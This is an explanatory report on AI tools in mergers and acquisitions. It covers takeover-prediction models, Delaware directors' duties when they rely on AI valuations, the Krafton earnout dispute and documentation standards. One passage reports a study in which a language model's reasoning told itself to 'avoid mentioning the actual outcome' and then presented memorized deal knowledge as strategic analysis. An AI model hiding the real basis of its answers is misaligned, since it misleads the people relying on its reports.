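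Training a model on equal numbers of targets and other companies inflates its scores, because they then reflect a market in which half of all companies receive bids. If the model gives a company an 80 percent chance of a bid, the odds are 4 to 1. In a market where 4 percent of companies receive bids, those odds have to be divided by 24, which leaves a chance of about 14 percent. The correction doesn't change how the companies rank, but it would change how a director reads the score.

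A board should ask how many companies the model searched in its test, how many of them received bids, how many the model listed as likely targets, how many of those were right, and how many real targets it missed. It should also ask how well a simple rule, such as picking the cheapest companies in the industry, would have done on the same data. The test period has to come after the training period. If the team studies only the top 20 names, the share of those 20 that is right matters more than the share for the whole list.

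These figures describe likely targets. To learn whether a tool finds good targets, directors need a record of which companies the team pursued from the tool's earlier lists, why the team dropped the rest, and how the acquisitions performed against the forecasts made at the time.

### Tests on real takeovers

In *Takeover Prediction and Portfolio Performance* (2001), Powell tried to improve on Palepu's test with shorter lists of companies with a higher probability of a bid. He trained a model on 471 British targets and 471 other companies and applied it to 1996. According to Tunyi, the model predicted bids for 216 companies, and seven of them (3.2 percent) received one. By comparison, buyers acquired roughly 5 percent of American listed companies in an average year between 1980 and 2011. Danbolt and colleagues recount that an investor who bought the predicted targets would have trailed the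 market by 11 percent, or similar-sized companies by 4 percent.

In Tunyi's review, studies of neural networks and other machine-learning techniques found limited evidence that these techniques consistently beat discriminant analysis, a simpler statistical method that takeover researchers had used since the early 1970s. The traits of targets also shifted. Most studies found that targets were smaller than other companies, but a study of British takeovers between 2001 and 2005 found that they were larger.

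Some studies reported profits. One European study found investors could earn unusually high returns from predicted targets, but it tested its model on the same companies it had used for training. Another found extra returns of up to 7.95 percent a year on American shares with high takeover scores. Those returns remained when the researchers removed the companies that received bids, so they did not come from correct predictions. Danbolt and colleagues found significant returns after screening predicted targets by size, debt and liquidity to remove distressed companies. Tunyi, a co-author, later noted that the screening did not fix the models' weak predictions.

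Morgan Stanley published both back-tested and live results for its index of possible takeover targets, which ranked companies on five financial ratios and chose the best 50. In back-tests from April 2001 to July 2007, the world version returned 17.1 percent a year, against 0.5 percent for a broad market index. When it ran live from July 2007 to April 2013, it lost 1.5 percent a year, while the market index lost 0.9 percent.

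Deutsche Bank's strategists used a more elaborate model, which included minute-by-minute share trading, to predict targets each month. On average, 0.8 percent of the companies it picked were targets, which Tunyi describes as worse than random. But an acquisition rate of 5 percent a year is only about 0.4 percent a month, so whether the model did better than random depends on what share of the companies in that sample received bids each month.

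Investment returns are a stricter test than a corporate buyer needs. An investor could earn nothing from a model that predicts bids well if share prices already reflected the chance of a takeover. The investor also loses money on every wrongly predicted target whose shares fall, while the pump maker loses only the time its staff spend on that company. Hit rates are more relevant to the pump maker, and Powell's was poor.

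### Text, networks and language models

Routledge and colleagues tested whether the section of the annual report where managers discuss results could improve predictions of which companies would receive or make a bid. They measured performance with a pseudo R², where 0 means no better than giving every company the average probability and 1 means perfect prediction. For targets, financial data alone scored 0.026, text alone 0.027 and the two together 0.029. The best version, which let the effect of each word depend on how highly investors valued the company, reached 0.034. Bidders were easier to predict. Financial data alone scored 0.070, and adding text raised this to 0.102. Companies' own reports seem to contain more signs of acquisitions they are planning than of offers they are about to receive.

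Other researchers model the market as a network of companies linked by their relationships. Venuti (2021), in *Predicting Mergers and Acquisitions using Graph-based Deep Learning*, reports 81.79 percent accuracy for such a model on validation data. How useful that accuracy is depends on how many of the examples were real deals. The model in the table above would be 80 percent accurate on a sample split evenly between deals and non-deals, but three-quarters of the companies it picked as targets in the real market would still be wrong.

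In *Pairwise acquisition prediction with SHAP value interpretation* (2021), Futagami, Fukazawa and colleagues predicted pairs of buyers and targets using deals from 2000 to 2018 in Crunchbase, a database of mostly young companies. They chose negative examples that resembled real deals, so that the model had to learn small differences. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each input mattered. Of the 22 most important features, 10 described companies' positions in investment and industry networks or how close the two companies were. These results show a deal team which features influence the model's predictions, but not whether the pairs with high scores made good deals.

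A simpler model can be both easier to explain and more accurate. In *Machine learning-based similarity measure to forecast M&A from patent data*, Albora, Straccamore and Zaccaria (2024) compared companies by their patents using a fully interpretable formula. The formula outperformed a "black box" network model on two deal databases, except when similar companies held patents in entirely different areas. Yang's network model estimates both who will make deals and when, updating the expected rate of deals as competitors buy. Yang reports that it predicted deals from 1997 to 2020 better than earlier methods, without rebalancing the data.

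A deal team can ask a language model to name acquisition targets. Merchant and Levy (2026) did this for large past acquisitions in *Forecasting With LLMs*. They gave the model a date about a year before each deal became public and asked which three companies the buyer would want to acquire over the next two years. For Microsoft in January 2021, seven of eight answers included Activision Blizzard, the games company it agreed to buy a year later. For the satellite company Viasat, five of eight included Inmarsat, its eventual target.

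The model had probably memorized the deals. Its written reasoning about Microsoft included a reminder to "avoid mentioning the actual outcome", followed by a wrong date for the announcement. The answer gave respectable strategic reasons, such as Microsoft's recent purchase of another games company, so a director who read only the answer would have seen good analysis. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it reason as of the stated date, Activision appeared in three of eight answers and Inmarsat in two. Merchant and Levy estimated that the models had almost no real ability to predict such deals. They used fairly small open models without company databases, so a commercial search tool might do better. Its supplier would need to show this on deals that could not have been in the model's training data.

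Language models have done better with a narrower question. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) tested whether a system could predict which announced deals would close.

The test covered 404 large deals in 42 countries and used only models whose training data ended before the test period. The researchers measured errors with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, weighted for balance between completed and failed deals. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The specially trained system scored 0.151, against 0.199 for probabilities drawn from market prices. General-purpose models with the same information scored between 0.201 and 0.259, so none of them beat the market. Models in this task have two advantages that they lack when picking a target: the buyer and target are already known,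 and there are many documents to read about them.

### Companies the list leaves out

A model cannot rank a company that is missing from its data. Routledge and colleagues began with 142,454 takeover bids made between 1995 and 2011. In about 61 percent of them, neither the buyer nor the target was a listed company. After the researchers matched the rest to American financial data and annual reports, they had 3,816 cases of a company receiving a bid. They therefore trained their model on listed American companies, and the patterns it found may not apply to the family-owned businesses that a mid-sized manufacturer usually buys.

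The database often has little data on the private companies it includes. A blank field for revenue growth can lower a company's score even if the business is doing well, depending on how the software fills in missing values. A patent-based search will also overlook a firm whose value lies in its service contracts.

If a language model suggests the candidates, well-known companies are likely to dominate the list. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to list past acquisitions similar to Pfizer's purchase of Medivation, then selected 30 for its test. The paper warns that the candidates reflect which deals were most prominent in the model's training data. A team that asks for "companies like our last acquisition" has the same problem, and may miss the small, little-known competitors it most needs help finding.

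Training on past deals can also narrow the list of targets. If the pump maker has always bought domestic companies from retiring founders, a tool trained on its deal history will rank more such companies highly, whether or not the earlier purchases succeeded. Models trained on a whole industry can reflect its trends. Companies often make acquisitions because their rivals have, and Yang's model uses this pattern to improve its predictions. The predictions are useful for guessing what a competitor will do next, but a buyer that treats them as advice could end up joining a merger wave just because other companies have.

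### When a rough list is good enough

Deal teams can reply that a screening tool only has to widen the search, because people check every name before the company spends much money. The example supports them. A team picking companies at random would have to examine about 2,100 to find 84 real targets, but only 372 using the model's list. The 288 wrong names take some analyst time to check, and any of them might still be worth approaching, since a company that nobody bought this year could be a good purchase.

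This argument holds if the tool adds names to those the team would have considered anyway and the team has time to examine them properly. It is weaker when the tool also removes names. In McKinsey's example, the tool reduced a database of millions of companies to several hundred candidates, and nobody could have reviewed the rest. People checking the remaining names would catch poor candidates but could not recover a good one that the tool had removed.

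The checkers also need to form their own view of each company before they see the score. Otherwise they may look for reasons to agree with it, and the board will receive what looks like two independent opinions in favor of the same target.

A team can test for omissions by asking salespeople, engineers and outside bankers to name promising companies before they see the list, then finding out why the tool ranked some of them low or never evaluated them. A random check is less useful because reviewing 100 of the 2,628 companies left off the list in the example would turn up only one or two of the 36 missed targets.

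## How much must directors understand by law?

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its law sets their directors' duties wherever the companies operate. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they vote. The duty of loyalty requires them to act honestly and in the interests of the company and its shareholders rather than their own.

If shareholders sue over a purchase that turned out badly, the court normally applies the business judgment rule. According to *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, the rule prevents courts from second-guessing independent directors who took due care, and the case depends on how they reached their decision. If the pump maker were a Delaware company, its board could overpay by a third and still win. The board would lose the rule's protection if it had been grossly negligent in informing itself, which Delaware judges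 describe as reckless indifference or conduct outside the bounds of reason. No statute lists what a director must know about a DCF or a machine-learning model, so the standard comes from court decisions.

### Smith v. Van Gorkom

In 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, a listed company that leased railcars, decided to look for a buyer. He was nearly 65, the company's retirement age. According to the court's opinion in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the finance chief, Donald Romans, had made rough calculations for a leveraged buyout, a purchase paid for mostly with borrowed money. He found that the company's cash flow could easily repay the debt at $50 a share but would struggle to at $60. Van Gorkom settled on $55 and had the controller test whether a buyer could repay the debt within five years at that price. He then proposed $55 to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist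 he knew socially, although nobody had worked out what Trans Union was worth.

Pritzker agreed to the price and demanded an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for Saturday, September 20, without telling most of the directors what it was about. At the meeting he spoke for twenty minutes, but did not mention that he had suggested the price himself or how he had chosen it. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study it. Romans had told senior managers that morning that a second study had produced a buyout price range of $55 to $65, but the board never saw the study. The directors approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, according to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law-review note on the case. The price was 48 percent above the previous day's closing price of $37.25.

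The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. They had not asked how the $55 price was set, and a premium over the share price did not establish what the whole company was worth. The majority said that a board does not always need an outside valuation, but if the directors had questioned Romans, they would have learned that his studies tested how much debt the company could repay, not how much it was worth. Four of the five outside directors were chief executives of other companies, and the majority accepted that the board knew the business well. Two of the five justices dissented, arguing that such experienced directors could judge an offer quickly.

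A director can make the same mistake with an AI valuation. The figure may be a prediction of the price at which the shares would trade, or of what similar buyers have paid, and neither is necessarily what the business is worth to the pump maker. Under the reasoning in Van Gorkom, the board has to find out what the figure measures, even if it leaves the calculation to others.

### Liability waivers

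The defendants in Van Gorkom settled for $23.5 million, and the court's decision alarmed directors and their insurers. In 1986 Delaware changed its corporation statute to let a company's charter waive directors' liability for damages when they breach the duty of care. A charter cannot waive liability for disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain. Most large Delaware companies have adopted a waiver.

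Shareholders who want damages from such a company's directors must therefore show much more than carelessness. In June 2026 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, dismissed a shareholder's suit over a biotech company's abandoned stock-market listing. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) reports that the charter's waiver required the shareholder to allege facts suggesting bad faith by each director, and the shareholder had not done so. Directors who carelessly approved a deal based on a faulty AI valuation would probably escape damages for the same reason.

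A court can still block a deal before it closes, and a waiver for directors doesn't cover their advisers. Royal Bank of Canada was liable for damages in the Rural/Metro case because it helped cause the directors' breach. An investment bank may therefore have more money at risk from a bad valuation than the directors who relied on it.

### Reliance on experts

Section 141(e) of the Delaware corporation statute fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person", such as an investment bank, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

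The first requirement is good faith, which means the director must actually have relied on the report and honestly believed it deserved her trust. The Trans Union directors argued that the statute protected their reliance on what Van Gorkom and Romans had told them. The court agreed that a spoken report could qualify, but found that these two did not, because Van Gorkom knew too little about the merger agreement he was describing and Romans had not valued the company. The court also held that good-faith reliance cannot be blind. A board in those circumstances had to ask questions, and reasonable questions would have revealed how little basis the two men had for their statements.

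An expert's competence depends on the subject. Wachtell Lipton treats a financial adviser as one of the experts on whom a board may rely, and such an adviser is competent to give an opinion on a discount rate or a choice of peers. But the adviser may know nothing about how a software company trained the machine-learning model that produced the comparable multiples. If the valuation depends heavily on that model, the directors need someone else who can vouch for it.

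Careful selection covers the adviser's experience, conflicts of interest and fee. An adviser paid only if the deal closes has a reason to find the price fair. When AI does much of the work, it would also be sensible to ask which tools the firm uses and who reviews their output. The statute's wording applies the conditions about competence and selection only to outsiders, and requires only good faith when directors rely on an employee's report.

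The Delaware Supreme Court described ways to defeat directors' defense that they relied on an expert in Brehm v. Eisner (2000), a dispute about a Disney executive's severance pay. One is to show that an important issue was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said. If an adviser's presentation gives different revenue figures for a company on two pages, the adviser's reputation may not excuse a board that ignores the difference.

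### Whether AI output qualifies

Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite* discusses how section 141(e) should apply to algorithms. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a director may rely on AI output under that section.

Those who favor protecting it directly can point to the statute's purpose of encouraging boards to use good information. Directors already rely on figures from accounting software, which are among the "records of the corporation". It would be odd to protect a figure only if an employee had retyped it. A model with a long record of accurate predictions might deserve more trust than an analyst with no record.

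The law's wording does not favor directors who rely directly on a program's output. Delaware's general definition of a "person" covers individuals and organizations such as companies and partnerships, but does not mention software. Directors can't question a program about its reasons as they can a banker, and a program has no license or reputation to lose. Treating any saved output as a company record would also mean, oddly, that a chatbot's answer had to meet fewer conditions than an investment bank's opinion. The company that supplies the software is a person under the definition, but it has usually never studied the target, and its terms of use often disclaim responsibility for the answers.

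A rule that protects the output only when an adviser or officer adopts it fits the statute better. A finance chief who presents an AI agent's discounted cash flow analysis is giving the board her own report, and a bank that signs a fairness opinion is giving its own opinion. But a signature could turn unchecked output into protected advice. Van Gorkom suggests a limit, because an officer's presentation did not qualify for protection when he didn't understand what he was presenting. A banker who cannot explain why the discount rate is 11.6 percent is in a similar position. Directors who know that nobody has checked the work would also struggle to show that they relied on it in good faith.

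The directors' own understanding of a model matters less than whether someone with the right expertise has examined its output and can answer for it. Boards already rely on actuaries and geologists whose methods they couldn't follow, and the statute exists largely for that reason. It therefore seems too strict to disqualify all output from opaque models, even after an adviser adopts it, on the ground that the directors have nothing to assess.

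Delaware judges have taken a similar approach to AI in court filings. Barnard and Lindenmuth (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom and the Courtroom*, describe Gupta v. Safko, in which a shareholder without a lawyer had apparently used AI to write his submissions. The court told him that using AI did not reduce his duty to make his submissions accurate, and required him to certify that he had checked any AI material in future filings. The case did not involve directors, so it is only weak evidence of how a judge might treat them.

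A director who asks a chatbot to value the target or summarize the board paper is in the weakest position. No officer or adviser has presented the answer to the company, so it is hard to see which part of section 141(e) would cover it. Losing that protection would not by itself make her liable. Shareholders would still have to prove gross negligence and, to recover damages, overcome any liability waiver in the charter.

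### Unexplained changes to a forecast

The target's directors usually face closer review than the pump maker's. When a board sells control of a company for cash, Delaware courts ask whether the directors acted reasonably to get the best price available. Laster (2018) applied this test in *In re PLX Technology Inc. Stockholders Litigation*, which concerned the sale of a chipmaker to Avago, a larger rival.

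In December 2013, PLX's managers prepared five-year projections, which the board approved and used in running the business. A DCF based on them valued the company well above the $6.50 a share that Avago would pay. In June 2014, during the negotiations, a board committee and its adviser, Deutsche Bank, had managers prepare a much lower set. Managers called it a "sensitivity case", but Deutsche Bank made it the base case for its valuation and relabeled the December projections the "Upside Case". Avago treated the lower set as a downside case and kept using the December projections as its base case.

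The directors noticed the change and asked for an explanation, but they approved the use of the lower projections without getting one. They then told shareholders that managers had prepared those projections in the ordinary course of business. Laster found that this statement breached the directors' duty of disclosure.

They also did not know what Avago expected to pay. In December 2013, Avago had told Deutsche Bank that it expected to pay about $300 million, or roughly $6.50 a share. Deutsche Bank passed this on to Eric Singer, an activist investor who chaired the committee and wanted a sale, but neither told the rest of the board. Laster found that the directors had breached their duties by running a sale without this information, although he did not consider the directors other than Singer morally to blame. By then the directors and Deutsche Bank had settled, leaving Singer's fund as the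 only defendant. The fund paid nothing because the shareholders failed to prove that PLX was worth the $9.86 a share they claimed. Laster found that the deal price was higher than the company's value on its own.

With AI, a forecast can change between two board meetings without anyone deciding to change it. An analyst may have used a newer model, added a document or run the agent again. Directors who see a lower forecast after a bid arrives should ask for both versions and the reason for each change. Being told only that the model updated its estimate would not be much better than the lack of explanation the PLX board accepted.

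### What a fairness opinion must disclose

A fairness opinion does not address whether the price is the best available or whether the board should accept it. FINRA's Rule 5150 applies if the adviser has reason to know that public shareholders will see the opinion. Besides the disclosures about independent verification and fairness committees, the adviser must state:

- whether its fee, or any other significant payment to it, depends on the deal closing
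- any material business relationships with either side during the past two years
- whether the opinion takes a view on what insiders will receive compared with shareholders

The firm also needs written procedures that state when it uses a fairness committee, how it brings in people from outside the deal team, and how it decides whether the valuation methods are appropriate. When a company cites an adviser's opinion to shareholders in a merger vote, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, requires it to describe the adviser's qualifications, methods and instructions. Delaware courts also expect a fair summary of the analysis behind the opinion.

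None of these rules expressly requires a firm to disclose that it used AI. FINRA reminded firms in 2024 that its existing rules apply to work done with language models, so a firm must supervise an agent's valuation as it would an analyst's. Firms don't disclose which spreadsheet program they used either, and they can argue that only the finished analysis matters because they take responsibility for all of it.

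The answer could change if AI use made another statement misleading. Fairness opinions usually list the documents that the adviser "reviewed". If an AI agent summarized 3,000 contracts and no banker opened them, shareholders could argue that "reviewed" was misleading. A court would ask whether a reasonable shareholder would have considered the lack of human review important in deciding how to vote. Directors can ask the adviser directly without waiting for a rule. Barnard and Lindenmuth recommend that directors find out how their briefing materials were prepared and who reviewed them.

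### The duty to oversee risk

Directors also have a duty to monitor the company between decisions. Lawyers call a shareholder suit over this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Court of Chancery decision (Rostocki, 2026, *Del. Boeing Ruling Shows How Compliance Defeats Caremark*). Shareholders must show that the board made no real effort to set up a system for reporting risks, or that it had such a system and deliberately ignored what it learned. Either failure counts as bad faith, so a charter waiver does not protect the directors.

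Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) concerned a board that allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. Products from Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no procedure for managers to report problems. Managers had received warnings that never reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that sold only food.

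Two cases against Boeing show how much a working oversight system helps directors. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a claim over the two crashes of the 737 MAX, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The defendants settled for $237.5 million. In August 2026 the same judge, Morgan Zurn, dismissed a claim over a door plug that blew out of a Boeing plane in 2024. By then Boeing had a safety committee and regular reports. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 95 pages of the shareholders' complaint described routine reports and presentations to the board. The shareholders cited these as evidence of ignored warnings, but they were also evidence that the board received information. Zurn wrote that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized", as Mondaq's *Delaware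 Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* reports.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI as of May 2026. *Operational AI Washing*, an undated Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman, also found no final decision. The August ruling for Boeing did not concern AI.

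Shareholders would find it hard to win such a claim over a single bad valuation. Judges give directors wide discretion over business risks, including the risk of paying too much, and much less over obeying the law. The pump maker also buys a company only every few years, so its valuation software is not as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. A pricing model is more central to a company like Zillow Offers, which used one to buy thousands of houses. If its board had never received a report on the model's errors, shareholders would have had a better argument, though the case would still have been hard to win.

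### Prompts and chats as evidence

A lawsuit over a deal may depend on what managers typed into a chatbot. In 2021 the South Korean game publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the game Subnautica, for $500 million plus an earnout, an extra payment that depended on later results. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, capped at $250 million, which it would reach at revenue of about $150 million (Will 2026, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*). The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for narrowly defined causes.

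In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected an earnout of $191.8 million, about twice Krafton's $93.5 million valuation of the studio. Chief executive Changhan Kim feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover". The head of corporate development warned him that firing the three for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, and its answer was also that the earnout would be hard to cancel.

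Kim kept asking, and ChatGPT produced a plan for what to do if negotiations failed. The plan included locking the studio out of its publishing platform and collecting material for a legal defense. Will found that Krafton followed most of it over the next month. On July 1 Krafton fired Gill and the founders, saying they intended to release Subnautica 2 too early. After the studio's former shareholders sued, Krafton dropped that reason and claimed instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data.

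Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about canceling the earnout. But the court had a Slack message in which he complained to a colleague about ChatGPT's answer, and it had the later plan, which he had shared with another executive.

In March 2026 Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and that its later reasons for the firings were pretexts. She reinstated Gill, extended the earnout period by the 258 days he had been absent, and left damages for a second phase. That phase never produced a decision. *Krafton, Unknown Worlds settle legal dispute over bonuses* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the parties settled and withdrew their lawsuits at the end of June. *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Gill left again.

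The case shows how an opponent could use the chats behind an AI valuation, though it concerned a buyer's conduct after a deal and does not settle whether a board may rely on such a valuation. Van Gorkom started with a price and told his controller to test the financing for it. An analyst who types "find assumptions that support $55" creates a dated record of doing much the same. A log can also help the defense, for instance by showing that the analyst finished the valuation before learning the seller's price.

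Such chats may have less protection than a conversation with a lawyer. Kobre & Kim's *Managing AI Governance Risks as U.S. Courts Expand Scrutiny of Corporate Decision-Making* (2026) cites United States v. Heppner, in which a federal court held that exchanges with a publicly available AI platform may not be privileged. Barnard and Lindenmuth think that Kim's strategy discussions would probably have stayed confidential if he had held them with his lawyers. Deleting logs after a dispute begins can count against a company, so the deal team needs to decide in advance which records to keep.

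Shareholders will not always see the AI prompts. Before suing, they can ask to inspect a Delaware company's books and records, but since a 2025 change in the law they generally get only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. They usually get chats and drafts only if a lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australian courts have asked directors to read more critically. In ASIC v Healey (2011), the country's corporate regulator sued directors of Centro, a shopping-center group that nearly collapsed when it could not refinance its debts. Centro's 2007 accounts listed as long-term about A$1.5 billion of debt that was due within a year. They also left out US$1.75 billion of guarantees that the group gave after the financial year ended. Managers prepared the accounts, and the auditor, PwC, missed the errors too.

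The directors said they had relied on competent people and a sound process, and had faced a huge volume of papers. Justice Middleton held that this was not enough, and that each director had to read the accounts, understand them and compare them with what he already knew about the company. The directors knew, or should have known, that large debts were falling due soon, so they could have spotted the mistake without being accountants. A board that receives too much paper can ask for less. The non-executive directors received no penalty beyond the court's declaration that they had broken the law. The chief executive paid a A$30,000 fine, and the finance chief received a two-year ban from managing companies.

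Centro concerned published accounts, for which Australian directors have a specific legal responsibility, so a court might be more lenient about a valuation. But Australia's rule on relying on experts is stricter than Delaware's. It presumes that reliance was reasonable only if the director independently assessed the advice, taking account of her knowledge of the company and its complexity. A director who knows that a target has just lost its largest customer would need to notice if an AI forecast showed the target's sales rising steadily.

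In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and experience that the job calls for. If the director has greater expertise, the court expects her to use it. A former investment banker on the pump maker's board would therefore have to examine a DCF more closely than a colleague from engineering, who would still have to meet the basic standard. After rogue trading destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court held that directors may delegate work but must keep enough understanding of the business to supervise it. (Financial supervisors in both countries apply further tests to the directors of banks.)

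British companies can't adopt a Delaware-style waiver, because the Act voids any provision that exempts directors from liability for negligence toward the company. A court may excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, but only after examining what she did.

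## What should the documentation behind an AI valuation contain?

A finance chief who presents an agent's DCF to the board, or a bank that bases a fairness opinion on one, has to be able to answer questions about it. Directors may ask the next day where the discount rate came from. A court may ask two years later, when the analyst has left and the software supplier has withdrawn the model, so the answer will depend on what the deal team saved.

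No single document suits everyone who needs one. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once. They add that a firm may document how a model works without its supervisors completely understanding it. Directors would get little from a 200-page file, and someone checking formulas would get little from a one-page summary. A company therefore needs three documents:

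| Document | Writer | Reader | What the reader must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file | The people who built or ran the model | Developers and validators | Rebuild the valuation and find the cause of any difference |
| Validation report | Someone who did not build the model | Executives who decide whether to use it | Judge whether the model suits this job, and on what conditions |
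| Board record | The officer or adviser who presents the valuation | Directors | See what the figure measures, what would change it and who answers for it |

The technical file should be complete enough that the validator can work from it alone, without asking the analyst about missing steps. Her report should list her objections and what the team did about each, because executives can't tell from a bare "pass" whether she tested the difficult parts. The board record should give a page reference for every figure, so the finance chief can answer a question about the growth rate during the meeting.

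### Records for a machine-learning model

The technical file for a machine-learning model starts by stating the model's purpose precisely enough to show what the model does not cover. "Valuing industrial companies" is too vague. "Predicting the ratio of market value to sales for listed North American industrial companies" shows that the result normally excludes a control premium and that the developers did not design the model for family-owned firms.

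The file then lists the data, its sources and the dates it covers. Under the IVSC's *International Valuation Standards* (2024), data should be accurate, complete, timely and traceable to its origin. (The IVSC, or International Valuation Standards Council, is a not-for-profit body that writes standards for valuers.) A model trained on share prices up to December 2025 reflects what investors were paying then, even if the valuation date is nine months later. Validators also need the training data's end date to confirm that a test used later data.

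Assumptions include choices that developers may consider routine, such as dropping loss-making companies or filling blank fields with the industry average. Either choice can distort the prediction for a company with unusual accounts.

Test results should come from companies and periods that the developers kept out of training, and should show the spread of errors as well as the average. A median error of 20 percent would mean that half of the test valuations were off by more than 20 percent, which is $333 million on a valuation of $1,667 million. If the median was 12 percent for large companies and 35 percent for small ones, a board buying a small company needs to see the figure for small companies.

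The file also lists the model's known limits, the uses the company has approved and the name of an owner who can stop people from using the model. It lists approved uses because people often find new ones. Zillow, for example, first published its Zestimate as a website estimate and later used it to make cash offers, so errors that had misinformed homeowners could now cost the company money. If one model's output feeds into another, as when a language model's score for management quality raises the discount rate in a valuation model, the file has to cover both.

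### Records for language models and agents

A language model needs a longer record because running it again may not reproduce the valuation. The deal team therefore has to save what happened at the time:

- the exact model version, its settings and the product built around it
- the full instructions, including the firm's standing ones and any price that the user mentioned
- copies of the source files as the agent received them, since a seller can replace a document in the data room
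- each tool call, meaning each search, calculation or other action the agent carried out with separate software, and the result
- every run, with the reason for discarding any of them
- every change a person made to the output, with the person's name, the time and the reason

Software suppliers often add their own hidden instructions and may refuse to reveal them. If they refuse, the team should record that it has not seen the instructions.

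To see what a finished spreadsheet leaves out, suppose an agent values the business from the earlier DCF example four times:

| Run | Cash next year | Discount rate | Growth | Value | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 10% | 3% | $1,429 million | Kept for comparison |
| 2 | $100 million | 9.5% | 3% | $1,538 million | Kept for comparison |
| 3 | $112 million | 9% | 3% | $1,867 million | Discarded because it counted a one-off $12 million insurance payment as yearly cash |
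| 4 | $100 million | 9% | 3.5% | $1,818 million | Used, after an analyst cut growth to 3% |

The final spreadsheet shows cash of $100 million, a discount rate of 9 percent, growth of 3 percent and a value of $1,667 million. The agent never produced that valuation. Someone who has only the spreadsheet can check the division but cannot tell that an analyst chose the growth rate, or that two runs used a higher discount rate and gave lower values. Running the agent again would not explain its four earlier answers.

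Asking the agent afterward why it chose 3.5 percent does not supply what is missing either, because the reply would be new text, not a record of the earlier run. The team can save most of the items on the list automatically if it turns on logging before the work starts. The team has to write down its reasons for discarding runs and changing assumptions by hand, preferably on the same day.

These logs will contain the seller's confidential information, so the company also needs to decide who can open them.

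### What professional standards require

The current IVSC standards, which took effect on January 31, 2025, require a valuer to understand how a valuation model operates, test it and analyze its outputs for accuracy. No model can produce a compliant valuation unless the valuer applies professional judgment. The documentation should cover why the valuer selected or built the model, its inputs and outputs, its limitations, and the quality checks and their results. In these standards, "should" means that the valuer has to comply unless she can show that an alternative is sufficient.

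The IVSC describes a model as transparent when everyone "preparing and relying on" it understands the model and its limitations. Read literally, this could include board directors. But the IVSC accepts in the next paragraph that a model may lack some of the desired characteristics, and it leaves the valuer to decide whether the model is still appropriate.

The standards are voluntary unless a law, a professional body or a contract requires them, and the IVSC does not check how valuers apply them. An investment bank advising the pump maker may therefore have no duty to follow them. The board can require compliance in the bank's engagement letter.

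The current edition of the International Valuation Standards (IVS) does not specifically require valuers to disclose that they used AI. Under a draft of the next edition, valuers would have to document significant AI use and the quality controls on it, and disclose the use in the final report, according to the IVSC's *IVS Exposure Draft Basis for Conclusions* (2026). They would also have to tell the client in advance about any significant use of AI whose reasoning they cannot readily explain or verify. The valuer would remain responsible for compliance. The consultation on the draft closed on April 30, 2026, and the proposed effective date is January 31, 2028.

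Valuers have a lot of discretion over what counts as "significant," because the IVSC defines it as greatly affecting the value in the valuer's own judgment. A valuer who approved a list of peers picked by an agent might decide that her approval, rather than the agent's selection, determined the result.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body whose members value property, businesses and other assets, has binding rules on AI. They took effect for all members and regulated firms worldwide on March 9, 2026 (RICS, 2026). The standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), applies when AI output has a material impact on a surveying service, for instance by supplying a significant part of an opinion. RICS considers its standards in disciplinary cases and expects that courts will probably do so too.

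For each such output, a surveyor must write down the assumptions, any concerns about reliability, the reasons for those concerns and whether anything could reduce them. The surveyor must then conclude whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose. If it can't, the firm must tell the client in writing. A named, qualified surveyor has to prepare or supervise this written decision and accept responsibility for using the output. A firm that produces outputs in large numbers can check random samples instead of writing a decision for each.

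The firm must tell clients in writing, before the work begins, when and why it will use AI. Clients can later ask for the firm's reliability decisions and an explanation of how the AI system works. The firm must not upload private and confidential data to an AI system without written consent from those affected. In a takeover, this could mean asking the seller for consent before an AI agent reads the data room.

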